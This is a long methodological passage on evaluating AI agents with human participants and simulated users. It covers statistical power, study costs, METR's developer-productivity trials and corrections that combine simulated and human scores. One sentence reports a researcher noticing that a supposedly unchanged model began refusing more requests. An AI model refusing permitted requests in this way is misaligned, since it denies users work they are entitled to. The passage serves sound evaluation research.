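A study with low power tends to overstate an effect when it does find one. If the true effect is d = 0.3 and each agent has 20 participants, the power is about 16%. To reach significance, the measured effect has to be at least 0.62, about twice the true size, and the significant results average about 0.78. If researchers mostly publish significant results, a reader will see an effect more than two and a half times as large as the real one.

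Bartlett and colleagues recommend describing such findings cautiously, for example by adding that the true effect may be smaller. They also write that underpowered studies are more likely to reach significance, which can't be right for a real effect, because power is the probability of reaching significance. Low power instead makes a significant result more likely to be badly exaggerated.

Small studies can also make it look as if simulation picked the wrong agent. With the same true effect of 0.3 and 20 people per agent, the worse agent comes out ahead about 17% of the time. A researcher who compares only the averages would then report a reversal that didn't happen. If the study has five kitchens and the results in each are independent, there is a 61% chance that at least one shows the wrong order. The same people usually play all the kitchens, so the results aren't fully independent, but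 a reversal in one kitchen of the cooking game is still weak evidence unless the gap is clear.

Requiring statistical significance removes most false reversals, but it works less well when the true effect is tiny. At d = 0.1 and 20 people per agent, only about 6% of studies reach significance, and nearly one in five of those rank the worse agent higher. A human study that ranks two agents little better than chance will also agree with the simulation about half the time, so its agreement is weak evidence that the simulation is accurate.

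### How researchers choose their samples

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* that Kelly Caine's 2016 survey of sample sizes at CHI, a leading conference on human–computer interaction, found a median of 20 participants and a 75th percentile of 46. The table gives the smallest effect that a study comparing two agents can detect with 80% power at various sample sizes. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.5 between each person's scores for the two agents.

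| Total participants | Each tries one agent | Each tries both |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 46 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 200 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

A typical study of this kind can therefore reliably detect only large effects, unless each person tries both agents. Wang and colleagues note that researchers often rely on rules of thumb, such as at least 12 participants, or on the sizes of a few earlier studies. These norms reflect what reviewers have accepted, which need not depend on the size of the effect a researcher hopes to find.

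Robotics papers rarely report a power calculation. Bartlett and colleagues examined the main proceedings of two human–robot interaction conferences, held in 2019 and 2020. Of the 68 papers that reported experiments with people, only five included a power analysis, and only three of those did it before collecting data. One of the three gave its requirement only as fewer than 250 people and tested 49. The other two tested more people than they needed; one tested 99 when the calculation called for 73. Without a power calculation, readers can't easily tell what a study could have found, though the study may still have been large enough. The audit covers only one year of each conference, and practice may have improved since then.

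One reason researchers leave out the calculation is that they have to guess the size of the effect before anyone has measured it. Published effects tend to be too large, and small pilots give unstable estimates, so a researcher who relies on either may recruit too few people. Repeated studies would give better estimates, but Wang and colleagues say that replications are rare in human–computer interaction and that researchers in the field don't value them highly. A sensible alternative is to plan for the smallest effect that would change a decision. A company that would switch agents only for a 10-point gain needs a study that can detect a gain of that size, whatever earlier studies found.

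Effect sizes are also easy to misread because several scales are in use. In *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues (2026) tested whether a robot should confirm what someone meant before acting on an indirect request. They calculated that an effect size of 0.25 required 27 people, checked this with a simulation that gave 28, and recruited 32. The 0.25 is on a scale used for regression, and it corresponds to d = 1.0 for a comparison of two equal groups. The calculation also used a one-tailed test, which needs fewer people. With only eight people in each of the four combinations of robot behavior, the study had little chance of detecting an interaction between confirming and misunderstanding unless it was very large.

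In the study's model of how much effort people felt they made, several standard errors are exactly 0.002, while others are between 0.8 and 1.9. Data from 32 people can't produce estimates as precise as 0.002 implies, so the fitting program probably failed, and the very small p-values that go with those errors are unreliable.

An effect size of 0.25 means something different in *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024), which reports 96.2% power to detect it with 38 people who each experienced every condition. The study doesn't name the scale. If it were d, a comparison of two conditions would have power of only about a third, so the authors presumably used Cohen's f, on which 0.25 corresponds to d = 0.5 for two groups. Bartlett and colleagues warn that Cohen's labels of "small", "medium" and "large" don't match across these scales either.

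### A cheap study that sizes an expensive one

*VID2REAL HRI* (Hauser, Chan and colleagues, 2024) used an online study to plan a study with a real robot. The online study showed 385 people videos of a four-legged robot that needed someone to open a door. The robot waited silently, asked for help aloud, turned its head toward the person and then the door, or combined the request with the head turn. Everyone saw all four versions and rated how socially intelligent the robot seemed.

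From these ratings, the team calculated that a study with 95% power would need 22 people to detect a difference in ratings between the silent robot and the one that spoke and moved its head. Detecting a difference between speech alone and head movement alone would take 6,902 people, because their average ratings differed by only 0.01 on a five-point scale. The team ran the first comparison with 26 people at a real door, 13 for each version, and the difference in ratings was just significant (p = .047).

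The method showed well which comparison was feasible, but 22 participants is too few. The team took its effect size from people who saw every version, then used it to plan a study in which each person saw only one. The paper's means and standard deviations give d = 0.93, so 95% power would need about 30 people per version. With 13 per version, the power was a little over 60%, so the team was somewhat lucky to get a significant result.

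The study would have depended far less on luck if it had measured only what people did. Eleven of the 13 people opened the door for the robot that spoke and moved its head, and one of 13 did so for the silent robot. A handful of people per version would usually be enough to detect a gap that large. Choosing a measure on which the agents differ sharply can reduce the number of participants needed more than any change to the analysis, as long as that measure is what people care about.

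### What a null result rules out

A nonsignificant result is informative only if the study could have detected an effect large enough to matter. Gong and colleagues planned for this when they tested techniques meant to help language models work out what a user thinks and wants. Some of these techniques had significantly improved automatic ratings of conversations about emotional support. The team then had 100 people discuss a personal problem, such as stress at work or trouble sleeping, and rank anonymous replies from different versions of a model over three rounds. Half compared four versions of GPT-4o, and the other half compared five versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

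The study measured how much people agreed on a ranking with Kendall's W, which is 0 when there is no agreement and 1 when everyone gives the same ranking. Detecting a W of 0.10 with 80% power required 37 people for GPT-4o and 30 for Llama, and the study had 50 for each. W was 0.015 for GPT-4o (p = .52) and 0.004 for Llama (p = .94), which is good evidence that people didn't share a strong preference for any version.

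A low Kendall's W, which measures how closely participants' rankings agree, doesn't rule out a modest shared preference. With two assistants, W equals (2p − 1)², where p is the win rate, so a W of 0.10 corresponds to a win rate of about 66%. The 58% win rate that Suh and colleagues found would give a W of only 0.026. Detecting that much agreement when people rank four assistants takes about 142 participants. A low W can also mean that people had strong but different preferences. Some participants wanted sympathy before advice, while others wanted a short list of things to do.

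A confidence interval shows the limits of a null result more clearly than a p-value does. When Suh and colleagues compared the assistant trained with a role-playing user to the untrained one, the interval for the trained assistant's win rate ran from 46.5% to 54.9%. Their data fit poorly with a true win rate of 58% but are consistent with one of 54%. Training with the role-playing user may have produced a small improvement that people would notice only over many conversations.

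Campos and Adorno (2024), in *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications*, use a 95% interval in a similar way. They decide in advance that effects between −0.1 and 0.1 are too small to matter. If the whole interval for an effect lies inside that range, they conclude that there is practically no difference. If it lies completely outside, they conclude that there is a difference. If it lies only partly inside, they draw no conclusion.

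In one of Campos and Adorno's experiments, 25 people copied sequences of colored blocks with help from a small humanoid robot that either only spoke or also used its gaze and colored eyes. With the harder sequences, people made fewer errors when the robot used its gaze. To estimate statistical power, the researchers simulated 1,000 repeats of the study from their fitted model, and 41% gave a clear result in favor of the more expressive robot on this measure. With the same number of participants, the figure was 90.3% for how efficient the interaction felt on the harder sequences and 0.5% for errors on the easy ones.

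These figures depend on the effects the study found, so if the effect measured in 25 people was exaggerated, 41% is too high. Power calculated directly from the observed effect is even less useful. As Bartlett and colleagues explain, this "observed power" only restates the p-value, and a result at exactly p = .05 always has an observed power of about 50%. Observed power can't show whether a null result came from a small sample or a small effect.

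Campos and Adorno's first experiment, with 26 people and a virtual agent, shows how easily an undecided result can be mistaken for a finding of no difference. The interval for the time people took included nearly medium-sized effects in both directions, so the result was undecided by their own rule, yet they report in the summary that time did not significantly change. Showing that a difference is negligible takes far more people than showing that a large one exists. Even if the measured effect were exactly zero, a study would need about 385 people, each trying both versions, for the 95% interval to fit between effect sizes of −0.1 and 0.1. It would need about 1,050 to have an 80% chance of such a result if there were truly no difference.

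## What human studies cost and what they miss

A study with a thousand participants is affordable if they can play a browser game at home, but even fifty can be hard to pay for if each person has to visit a laboratory and use a robot. Either way, the study measures how people behave as participants, which may differ from how they would use the same agent in ordinary life.

### What a participant costs

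Zhang and colleagues recruited the 73 people in their cooking-game study through Prolific, a website where people do paid research tasks. Each received $11 for a session with a median length of 34 minutes, a total of $803 before the website's fees. Everyone played one 200-step game with each of six agents, in one of two kitchens, so the 438 games cost about $1.83 each in payments. The team's training program ran about 30,000 steps a second, so it could simulate 438 games in about three seconds.

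The table shows the cost of comparing two agents with 80% power at $11 a person. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.5 between each person's two scores.

| Difference to detect | Each person tries one agent | Each person tries both |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.5 | 126 people, $1,400 | 32 people, $350 |
| d = 0.25 | 500 people, $5,500 | 126 people, $1,400 |
| d = 0.1 | 3,140 people, $35,000 | 785 people, $8,600 |

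Sessions with only one or two agents would be shorter, so the real costs could be somewhat lower. The choice of statistical test also affects the cost, because it changes how many participants are needed. Zhang and colleagues compared the agents' scores with Welch's t-test, which assumes that different people played with each agent. If people's scores with two agents had a correlation of 0.5, a test that paired each person's scores would have been about as sensitive with half as many participants.

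McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, paid less for a similar cooking game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, at $1.50 for about 15 minutes plus a bonus of up to $1.50. But they excluded 6 of the 29 people who played with an agent because they did almost nothing or left the page for most of a game. At that rate, a team that needs 126 usable participants would need to recruit about 159.

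Ethics boards approved both studies. Researchers normally need this approval before recruiting anyone, so even a 15-minute online game takes longer to arrange than a simulated test.

Laboratory studies are slower because each robot can usually serve only one person at a time. With one robot and five sessions a day, testing 126 people takes five working weeks. In the glove study by Alcolea and colleagues, 48 people made four visits each, or 192 in all. At invented prices of $40 an hour for two hours of a researcher's time and $30 for the participant per visit, those visits would cost about $21,000, or 26 times what Zhang and colleagues paid their participants. Costs like these probably help explain why Reddy and colleagues tested their drone with only four people.

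Skilled participants are expensive even without special equipment. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, paid programmers $150 an hour to test AI coding tools. The programmers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, so the work alone cost about $74,000 for only 16 participants.

Some teams recruit cheaper substitutes for the people they want to study. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run trials of how AI affects people's performance. One had studied legal work with law students because practicing lawyers cost too much. The trials discussed in the interviews ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

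### Developers working on their own tasks

The trial by Becker and colleagues at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, is unusual because participants pursued their own goals. Each developer listed real tasks on a software project, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then chose at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. Since the same people worked under both conditions, differences in skill largely canceled out.

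Before starting, the developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterward they believed it had shortened them by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The raw gap was 34%, but the tasks that allowed AI happened to be somewhat harder by the developers' own estimates, and the 19% figure adjusts for this.

METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. It had 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports the results of both trials.

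| Group | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, February–June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The first interval includes both a negligible slowdown and a severe one, and the other two include the possibility of no effect. The participants in the first trial were also a narrow group. Of the 51 developers who expressed interest, the team kept about 20 with long experience of their projects, and several of those dropped out. The 16 who remained had worked on their projects for five years on average. Becker and colleagues say that AI might well speed up people working on new projects or unfamiliar code.

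### Why METR changed the design

The larger problem in the second trial was that many developers held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had done this, and one avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Other developers declined to take part, partly because they did not want to work without AI and probably also because METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour.

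A trial can miss time that AI saves if developers choose which tasks to include. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours with or without AI, and the tenth takes two hours with AI and twenty without. AI would cut her total time from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If she keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero. Recruiting more developers who make the same choice would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it.

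Some of this selection already occurred in the first trial. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, by one participant, describes withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

Other problems arose after tasks were randomly assigned. One developer in the second trial completed none of the tasks meant to be done without AI. Some developers worked on other things while an AI agent ran, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken. METR concluded that AI had probably sped developers up by more than the estimates, but that the data were only very weak evidence of how much.

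A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to estimate the effect of the missing tasks and developers. The measured speed-up was 6% overall, and the estimate rose to 20% under assumptions that deliberately favored AI. The 20% estimate isn't a best guess, but it suggests that selection could change the result by more than the speed-up the trial measured.

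METR considered several replacements, including shorter and better-paid experiments, surveys, records of ordinary use and fixed tasks. It piloted the fixed-task approach in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Each participant was randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models and had eight hours to make the same program run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

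In this design, all participants can use AI and none can hold back a task. But it can't show how either model compares with working without AI, and participants no longer choose their own work.

The tools also change faster than researchers can test them. The 2025 participant warned that it would be a mistake to still cite the first result three months later. The medical trial by Bean and colleagues appeared in 2026 but tested models from 2024. An agent can even change during a study. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that what was supposedly the same model had begun to refuse more requests. With simulated users, a team can rerun its test on a new agent the same day instead of recruiting people again.

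### Assigned goals and substitute users

Trials with assigned programming tasks have found large benefits from AI. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelancers to write the same simple web server, and those with the coding tool GitHub Copilot were 56% faster (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers a more complex task and found a speed-up of about 21%, with a wide confidence interval (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024).

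Assigning the task can change how useful the assistant is, because an assigned task is usually new to everyone, and people have more to gain from help with unfamiliar code than with a project they have worked on for five years. The slowdown in METR's first trial may still have little to do with who chose the tasks, since the trials also used different tools and different kinds of programmers.

Assigning goals to participants could also affect a comparison between agents that infer goals and agents that follow commands. A participant who has just read a precise instruction can repeat it to the agent, which favors agents that follow commands. Someone with only a rough idea of what she wants might benefit more from an agent that infers her goal, but she might also change her mind and leave that agent pursuing the wrong one. A study with assigned goals can't show which happens more often.

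Human participants are often substitutes for the intended users too. Everyone who tried Erickson and colleagues' virtual care robots or Javdani and colleagues' robot arm was able-bodied. The cooking-game players in Zhang and colleagues' study were as old as 72, but their median age was 28.5.

Able-bodied people can make a care robot look better than it is, because they can lean toward the spoon when it feeds them. With someone who cannot move her upper body, the robot's success rate might be closer to its rate with the simulated people, who held still.

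People who need such devices usually take part in research only in small numbers. Willett and colleagues, for example, modeled three participants in a clinical trial of brain–computer interfaces. Even when everyone can use a product, results can depend heavily on who is chosen to test it. The customer-service agent tested by Seshadri and colleagues had a success rate 11 points lower with one group of Americans than with another.

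### Short sessions, expectations and hidden help

McDonald and Gonzalez had people play 20 games in a row with the same partner. Pairs of people improved steadily, while people paired with an agent showed no significant change, probably because the agent could do most of the work itself, which hid any learning by the person. A study that stopped after a few games would have understated how good a human partner becomes. Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues played only one game with each agent.

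Becker and colleagues found no clear learning effect over developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, the AI code editor most of them used. But one researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected complete beginners to gain little from AI at first and perhaps much more after six months of learning to use it.

Expectations are harder to remove, because people can tell when they are using AI. After about 30 hours of work each, the developers in METR's first trial still believed that AI had saved them time, when it had slowed them down. People's ratings of how much an assistant helped may therefore partly reflect what they expected. METR (2026) has also surveyed people about how much AI speeds up their work, and calls surveys cheap and useful but flawed, because people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Expectations matter less when participants compare two unnamed assistants,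 because they have no reason to expect more from one than from the other.

Participants can also use AI when they aren't supposed to. In 54 screen recordings from METR's first trial, Becker and colleagues found three cases of cheating. If 30% of a control group secretly got the full benefit of an assistant, a true gain of 10 points would look like 7. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed lending participants restricted laptops, or letting them admit to cheating afterward without penalty so the team can remove their data.

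If participants in a study comparing people with simulated users secretly had a chatbot write their messages, the two groups would seem more alike than they are.

Dashes can be used to estimate roughly how many of the participants' messages were written by chatbots in the customer-service study by Zhou and colleagues. In that study, 1.7% of people's messages contained a dash, compared with 59% of messages from a simulated customer. If chatbots always used dashes that often, they could have written at most about 3% of the participants' messages. The true share could be higher, because other models may use fewer dashes and people may edit them out.

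### When a simulation and a human study disagree

A human study may be less like ordinary use than a simulation is, so if an agent scores differently with study participants than with simulated users, the simulation is not necessarily at fault.

In the customer-service study by Seshadri and colleagues, the agent succeeded with 50% of simulated customers and 45% of US participants, so the simulation seems to overstate the success rate by about 5 points. However, the customer alone was at fault in 62% of the failed conversations with people that the team examined. If that share holds for all such failures, about 34% of the conversations with people failed solely because of customers' mistakes.

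Suppose a third of those mistakes, affecting about 11% of all conversations, came from forgetting a detail of someone else's instructions, and the agent would otherwise have succeeded. Its success rate with real customers would then be about 56%, which the simulation would underestimate by 6 points and the human study by 11. But real customers may be less patient than paid participants, which could push the true rate below both estimates. The 5-point gap between the estimates is consistent with either case.

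A human study can also rank agents wrongly if its participants help one agent more than another. If able-bodied participants lean forward to reach the food, a feeding robot that stops short of the mouth may score as well as one that reaches all the way, even though only the second works for someone who can't lean.

Companies can study ordinary use during product launches. One of the researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that companies often release a new system in stages because they can't give it to everyone at once. If server capacity or location, rather than user choice, determines who gets it first, a company can compare those who have it with those still waiting. This costs little extra, and the users bring their own goals. But the company has no written record of those goals to use when judging whether the agent helped.

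## Combining many simulated trials with a few human ones

A developer with a fast simulator and money for only a few participants can use the human results to check the simulator's ranking of agents or to correct its scores. Both uses need less human data than a study with only human trials, though the reduction is often smaller than hoped.

### Pairs with a known order

Researchers who study search engines worked out a simple way to check a simulated user. In *An Exploration of Tester-based Evaluation of User Simulators*, Labhishetty and Zhai (2021) proposed trying it on systems whose order the researcher already knows. They call such a set of systems a tester. With pairs of systems, the method has three steps:

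1. The researcher collects pairs of systems and writes down which one in each pair should do better.
2. The simulated user tries both systems in each pair on the same tasks.
3. The researcher counts how often the better system scores higher.

A simulated user that guessed at random would get at least seven of ten pairs right about 17% of the time, and at least nine right about 1% of the time. Seven out of ten is therefore weak evidence that a simulated user does better than chance. The evidence is weaker still if the ten pairs come from only five systems, because each system then appears in four of the pairs.

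The known order can come from a human study, but Labhishetty (2023), in *Models and evaluation of user simulation in information retrieval*, counts it as an advantage that the method does not necessarily need data from real users. A researcher can damage a search engine on purpose and expect the damaged version to perform worse. This takes little effort, but the test is easy to pass. A simulated user that ranks a good agent above a broken one may still misjudge two good agents, especially if one asks many questions and the other asks few.

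A simulator can also rank agents in the right order but misjudge the size of the differences between them. *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access* (2024) criticizes pairwise checks for ignoring absolute differences in scores. A simulator that turned every 6-point lead into a 30-point lead would pass such a check.

A simulated user that looks realistic still needs to be tested. *SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) found that realism can be misleading about how accurately a simulated user ranks systems. The study compared four simulated searchers on ten artificial search systems of varying quality, which make 45 pairs. On one collection of real search sessions, the searcher that was hardest for a classifier to tell from real people ranked 40 pairs correctly, while the easiest to tell apart ranked 44 correctly. Over 48 tests on two collections,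 the classifier's results had almost no relationship with ranking accuracy (r = 0.09). A narrower measure, how closely the simulated searchers matched real ones in how far down the results they clicked, correlated more strongly with ranking accuracy (r = 0.43).

Zerhoudi's reference ranking of the ten systems came from judgments of which documents were relevant, and nobody used the systems. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) points out that such collections of judgments amount to a simplified simulated user. The experiment therefore shows agreement with a standard benchmark, but not necessarily with people.

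Comparing rankings can reveal favoritism that other checks miss, but only if there is a lot of it. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues mixed conversations in which the simulated user was lenient toward one chosen agent into sets of ordinary conversations. They tested how well a ranking comparison could tell the mixed sets from the ordinary ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The comparison scored 0.99 when all of that agent's conversations were lenient, 0.84 when half were, and only 0.55 when a tenth were.

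### A human check on some of the tasks

A simulator that ranks old agents correctly may still misjudge a new one, so it is safer to test new agents with people too. To compare two agents, the developer runs both on every task in simulation, has people do a subset of the tasks with the same agents, and reports the difference between the agents' average results with people, along with its confidence interval. If the interval includes zero, the human trials haven't shown which agent is better, even if the averages rank the agents in the same order as the simulation.

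Suppose the simulation shows a clear difference between the agents on 50 of 200 tasks and a tie on the other 150. A human study that used only the 50 would leave out any task where the simulation missed a real difference. It is better to draw 30 tasks at random from each group and weight the results by the size of the group. If the goal-inferring agent leads by 16 points on the first group and trails by 4 on the second, its overall lead is 0.25 × 16 − 0.75 × 4, or 1 point. The unweighted average would be 6 points. The developer should also rerun the simulation on the chosen tasks, because some of the original differences will have been due to chance.

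Robotics researchers sometimes choose each real trial based on earlier ones. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) does this with a limit of 100 trials, varying the camera viewpoint, table height and object position. A statistical model predicts how the robot will do under different conditions, and a selection rule uses the predictions to pick the next trial. This can make good use of a small number of trials, but their plain average is a biased estimate of overall performance.

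### Correcting the simulated average

Human results can also correct a simulated score directly. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference, and it is closely related to an older technique called control variates. It works like this:

1. Collect a large set of tasks that represents the intended use, and run the agent on all of them with a simulated person.
2. Pick n of the tasks at random and have real people do them with the same agent.
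3. On those n tasks, subtract each simulated score from the human score and average the differences.
4. Add that average to the simulated average.

In symbols,

corrected score = (1/N) Σⱼ Sⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ (Hᵢ − Sᵢ),

where S is a simulated score, H is a human score, j runs over all N simulated tasks and i runs over the n tasks that people also did. The second term estimates the simulator's bias.

The table applies the formula to invented scores for two agents, with 1,000 simulated tasks and 50 human ones.

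| | Agent that infers the goal | Agent that follows commands |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated average, all 1,000 tasks | 80% | 70% |
| Simulated average, the 50 paired tasks | 78% | 71% |
| Human average, the 50 paired tasks | 60% | 57% |
| Correction (points) | −18 | −14 |
| Corrected score | 62% | 56% |

The goal-inferring agent leads by 10 points in simulation and by 3 among the people tested. The correction raises the 3-point lead to 6 because the simulated scores suggest that the 50 tasks were slightly harder than average for the goal-inferring agent and slightly easier than average for the other agent.

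The correction removes even a large bias in the simulated scores, but its precision is limited by how much the difference between human and simulated scores, H − S, varies from task to task. If H and S have the same variance and correlation r, the variance of H − S is 2(1 − r) times the variance of H. The corrected score is therefore less precise than the human average alone when r is below 0.5.

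The remedy is to give the simulation less weight:

corrected score = H̄ + λ (S̄_all − S̄_paired).

H̄ is the human average, and the two S̄ terms are the simulated averages on all the tasks and on the paired ones. Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula. The variance of H − λS is

σ_H² − 2λ r σ_H σ_S + λ² σ_S²,

where σ_H and σ_S are the standard deviations of the human and simulated scores. This is smallest when λ = r σ_H/σ_S, and it then equals σ_H²(1 − r²). With many simulated trials, n people therefore count as about n/(1 − r²). The table shows what this means for 60 people, assuming equal spread.

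| Correlation of paired scores | Plain correction (λ = 1) | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 43 people | 66 people |
| 0.5 | 60 people | 80 people |
| 0.7 | 100 people | 118 people |
| 0.9 | 300 people | 316 people |

A correlation of 0.7 roughly doubles the effective sample size, while 0.3 adds only a tenth. Simulated users of chatbots seem closer to the lower figure. In *SimulatorArena*, the better simulated users' ratings of single conversations had rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.36 with people's ratings. If the ordinary correlations are similar, adding simulations to a study with 60 participants would be equivalent to having 67 to 69 participants. This gain may still be worthwhile, because the simulated evaluations cost less than 3% as much as the human ones.

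### Savings with robots and cars

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) measured how much simulation reduces the number of real trials needed to evaluate a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down. They gathered about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a digital model of each from a single photograph. Each estimate of the robot's performance used real and simulated trials with 60 of these objects, plus simulated trials with up to 700 others.

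For one control program, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. The correction reduced the width of the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. Matching that width without the correction would have taken about 82 objects instead of 60, so it saved over a quarter of the real trials. The formula above gives about 125 instead of 82. Part of the shortfall probably comes from the intervals the team chose, which are valid for small samples but wider than the usual ones.

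A second program had a correlation of 0.59 and saved over 20%. But when the team used only the three easier starting positions for the object, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the savings disappeared. The robot succeeded more often from those positions, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained. The same problem is likely for any agent that succeeds on nearly every task.

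Badithela and colleagues also warn about the weighted version of the correction. They tested it with a second simulation instead of the real world so they had a good estimate of the true score. As they added simulated trials, the standard control-variate intervals contained the true score less often than they should have. The method must estimate variances from the few paired trials, and it can easily make the result look too certain.

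The largest saving comes from work on self-driving cars. *Sim2Val* (2025) used a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives, and found a correlation of 0.995 between how close the car came to other objects at intersections in the recordings and in the reconstructions. With 138 paired recordings and 781 more simulated trials, the estimate was as precise as one from 807 real recordings alone. At that correlation, the formula gives almost 14,000 recordings, but it assumes unlimited simulated trials. A person helped by an agent is much harder to reconstruct than a recorded drive.

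*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to robots that do delicate work with their hands. All three applications correct the score of a machine acting without a human partner, so they don't show how much the method would save with assistive agents.

### Differences between people

Pairing human and simulated trials by task removes only the chance variation in which tasks people got. Suppose a skilled player and a beginner build the same house with the same agent and score 90 and 40. A simulated score that depends only on the house and the agent is the same for both, so adjusting for it doesn't reduce the 50-point difference.

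If the scores of two random people doing the same task correlate at c, no simulated score based on the task alone can correlate with one person's score at more than √c. With c = 0.25, even a perfect simulator would reach a correlation of only 0.5, and 60 people plus many simulated trials would give an estimate about as precise as 80 people alone. This limit may be low in practice, because two *SimulatorArena* participants with the same math problem and the same assistant often got different results.

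A developer can make the simulated trials more informative by giving the simulated person some facts about the participant, such as her score in a practice round. These facts must be collected before the test, since a profile based on the test conversation would leak the result. It is usually simpler to have each participant try both agents, so that differences in skill between participants cancel out in the comparison.

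### A separate correction for each agent

Measuring the simulator's bias with one agent and applying the same correction to the rest leaves the simulated gaps between agents unchanged. In the invented example, subtracting 18 points from both agents gives 62% and 52%, a gap of 10 points, as in the uncorrected simulation. A shared correction therefore assumes that there is no differential bias, which is what the human study was meant to check.

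Zhou, Sun and colleagues had people do all 165 τ-bench customer service tasks, but with only one agent. Their results could therefore correct that agent's simulated score, but not a second agent's. Their User-Sim Index, which describes how closely a simulated customer resembles people, can't correct a second agent's score either.

When the aim is to compare two agents, the relevant correlation is between the difference in their scores with people and the difference in their scores in simulation. This correlation may be much lower than the one between each agent's human and simulated scores. If a task is hard for everyone, both agents score badly on it with people and in simulation, which raises the correlation for each agent's scores but doesn't help determine which agent is better.

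### When several simulators agree

Developers can also check a comparison without human participants by repeating it with several simulated people and seeing whether the ranking holds. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *HAS-BENCH*, which tested whether agents do better alone or with a simulated human collaborator who could answer questions, give feedback and approve actions. They ran 60 tasks, ten from each of six areas such as coding, bargaining and airline service. The table converts their percentages to numbers of tasks.

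| Agent | Simulated person | Tasks completed, of 60 | Gain over working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 9 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | 16 | +7 |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | 20 | +11 |
| GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 | +9 |
| GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 24 | +15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None | 5 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | +2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | 13 | +8 |

Every combination did better than the agent alone, although a gain of two tasks could easily be chance. The size of the gain varied much more, and for GPT-4.1 it more than doubled from one simulated person to another. Two of the simulated people were paired with both agents. GPT-4.1 completed more tasks than Claude Sonnet 4 with each of them, but by 3 tasks with one and 11 with the other. These results are better evidence for the rankings than for the size of the differences.

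The findings support the claim only for simulated people. All four were language models playing the same roles with the same private information, and GPT-4.1 judged every result. Human reviewers checked whether a sample of the scenarios was realistic, but the team did not test whether the simulated people behaved like real ones.

Using several simulators does not remove the errors they share. Suppose four simulated people all overstate an agent's lead by 10 points because they answer every question, and each also has an error of its own with a standard deviation of 4 points. Averaging the four reduces the standard deviation of the individual errors to 2 points, but the shared 10-point error remains. Their close agreement would make the wrong answer look more certain. Something like this probably happened to Suh and colleagues, whose assistant clearly beat its untrained version with several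 simulated users but not with people.

Weighting simulators by how well they agree with one another can make an evaluation less accurate. In *RATE*, Labhishetty and Zhai (2022) estimate the reliability of testers and simulated users from each other over repeated rounds. A similar method worked well for Zerhoudi, giving a weight of 0.19 to a simulated searcher that ignored relevance and about 1.2 to the others. But if four simulated users are too patient and a fifth is realistic, the realistic one could lose most of its weight because it disagrees with the rest.

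Varying how the simulated person behaves is probably more useful than varying which model plays the part. When Wu, Huang and colleagues changed only the simulated person's personality, the success rate varied by 63 percentage points in bargaining, 33 in research and 22 in coding, but by less than 7 in customer service. If two agents swap rank when the simulated person becomes impatient or says less, the developer knows what to examine with real people.

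### A plan for 60 participants

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a goal-inferring agent beats a command-following one in a building game like the one Laidlaw and colleagues used, but with text chat added. Both agents can read the player's messages, but the goal-inferring agent also watches what the player does and starts helping unasked. The score is the percentage of the house finished in ten minutes. Goal inference costs more to run, so the developer will adopt it only if it adds at least 10 percentage points.

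Before recruiting anyone, the developer collects 400 house designs and runs both agents on all of them, using simulated people that neither agent trained with. Some make more mistakes than others, some type very little, and some quit if the agent gets in the way. The developer picks the simulated person who best matches earlier recordings of people as the basis for the correction, and writes down the analysis plan. Suppose the goal-inferring agent leads by 10 points with this simulated person.

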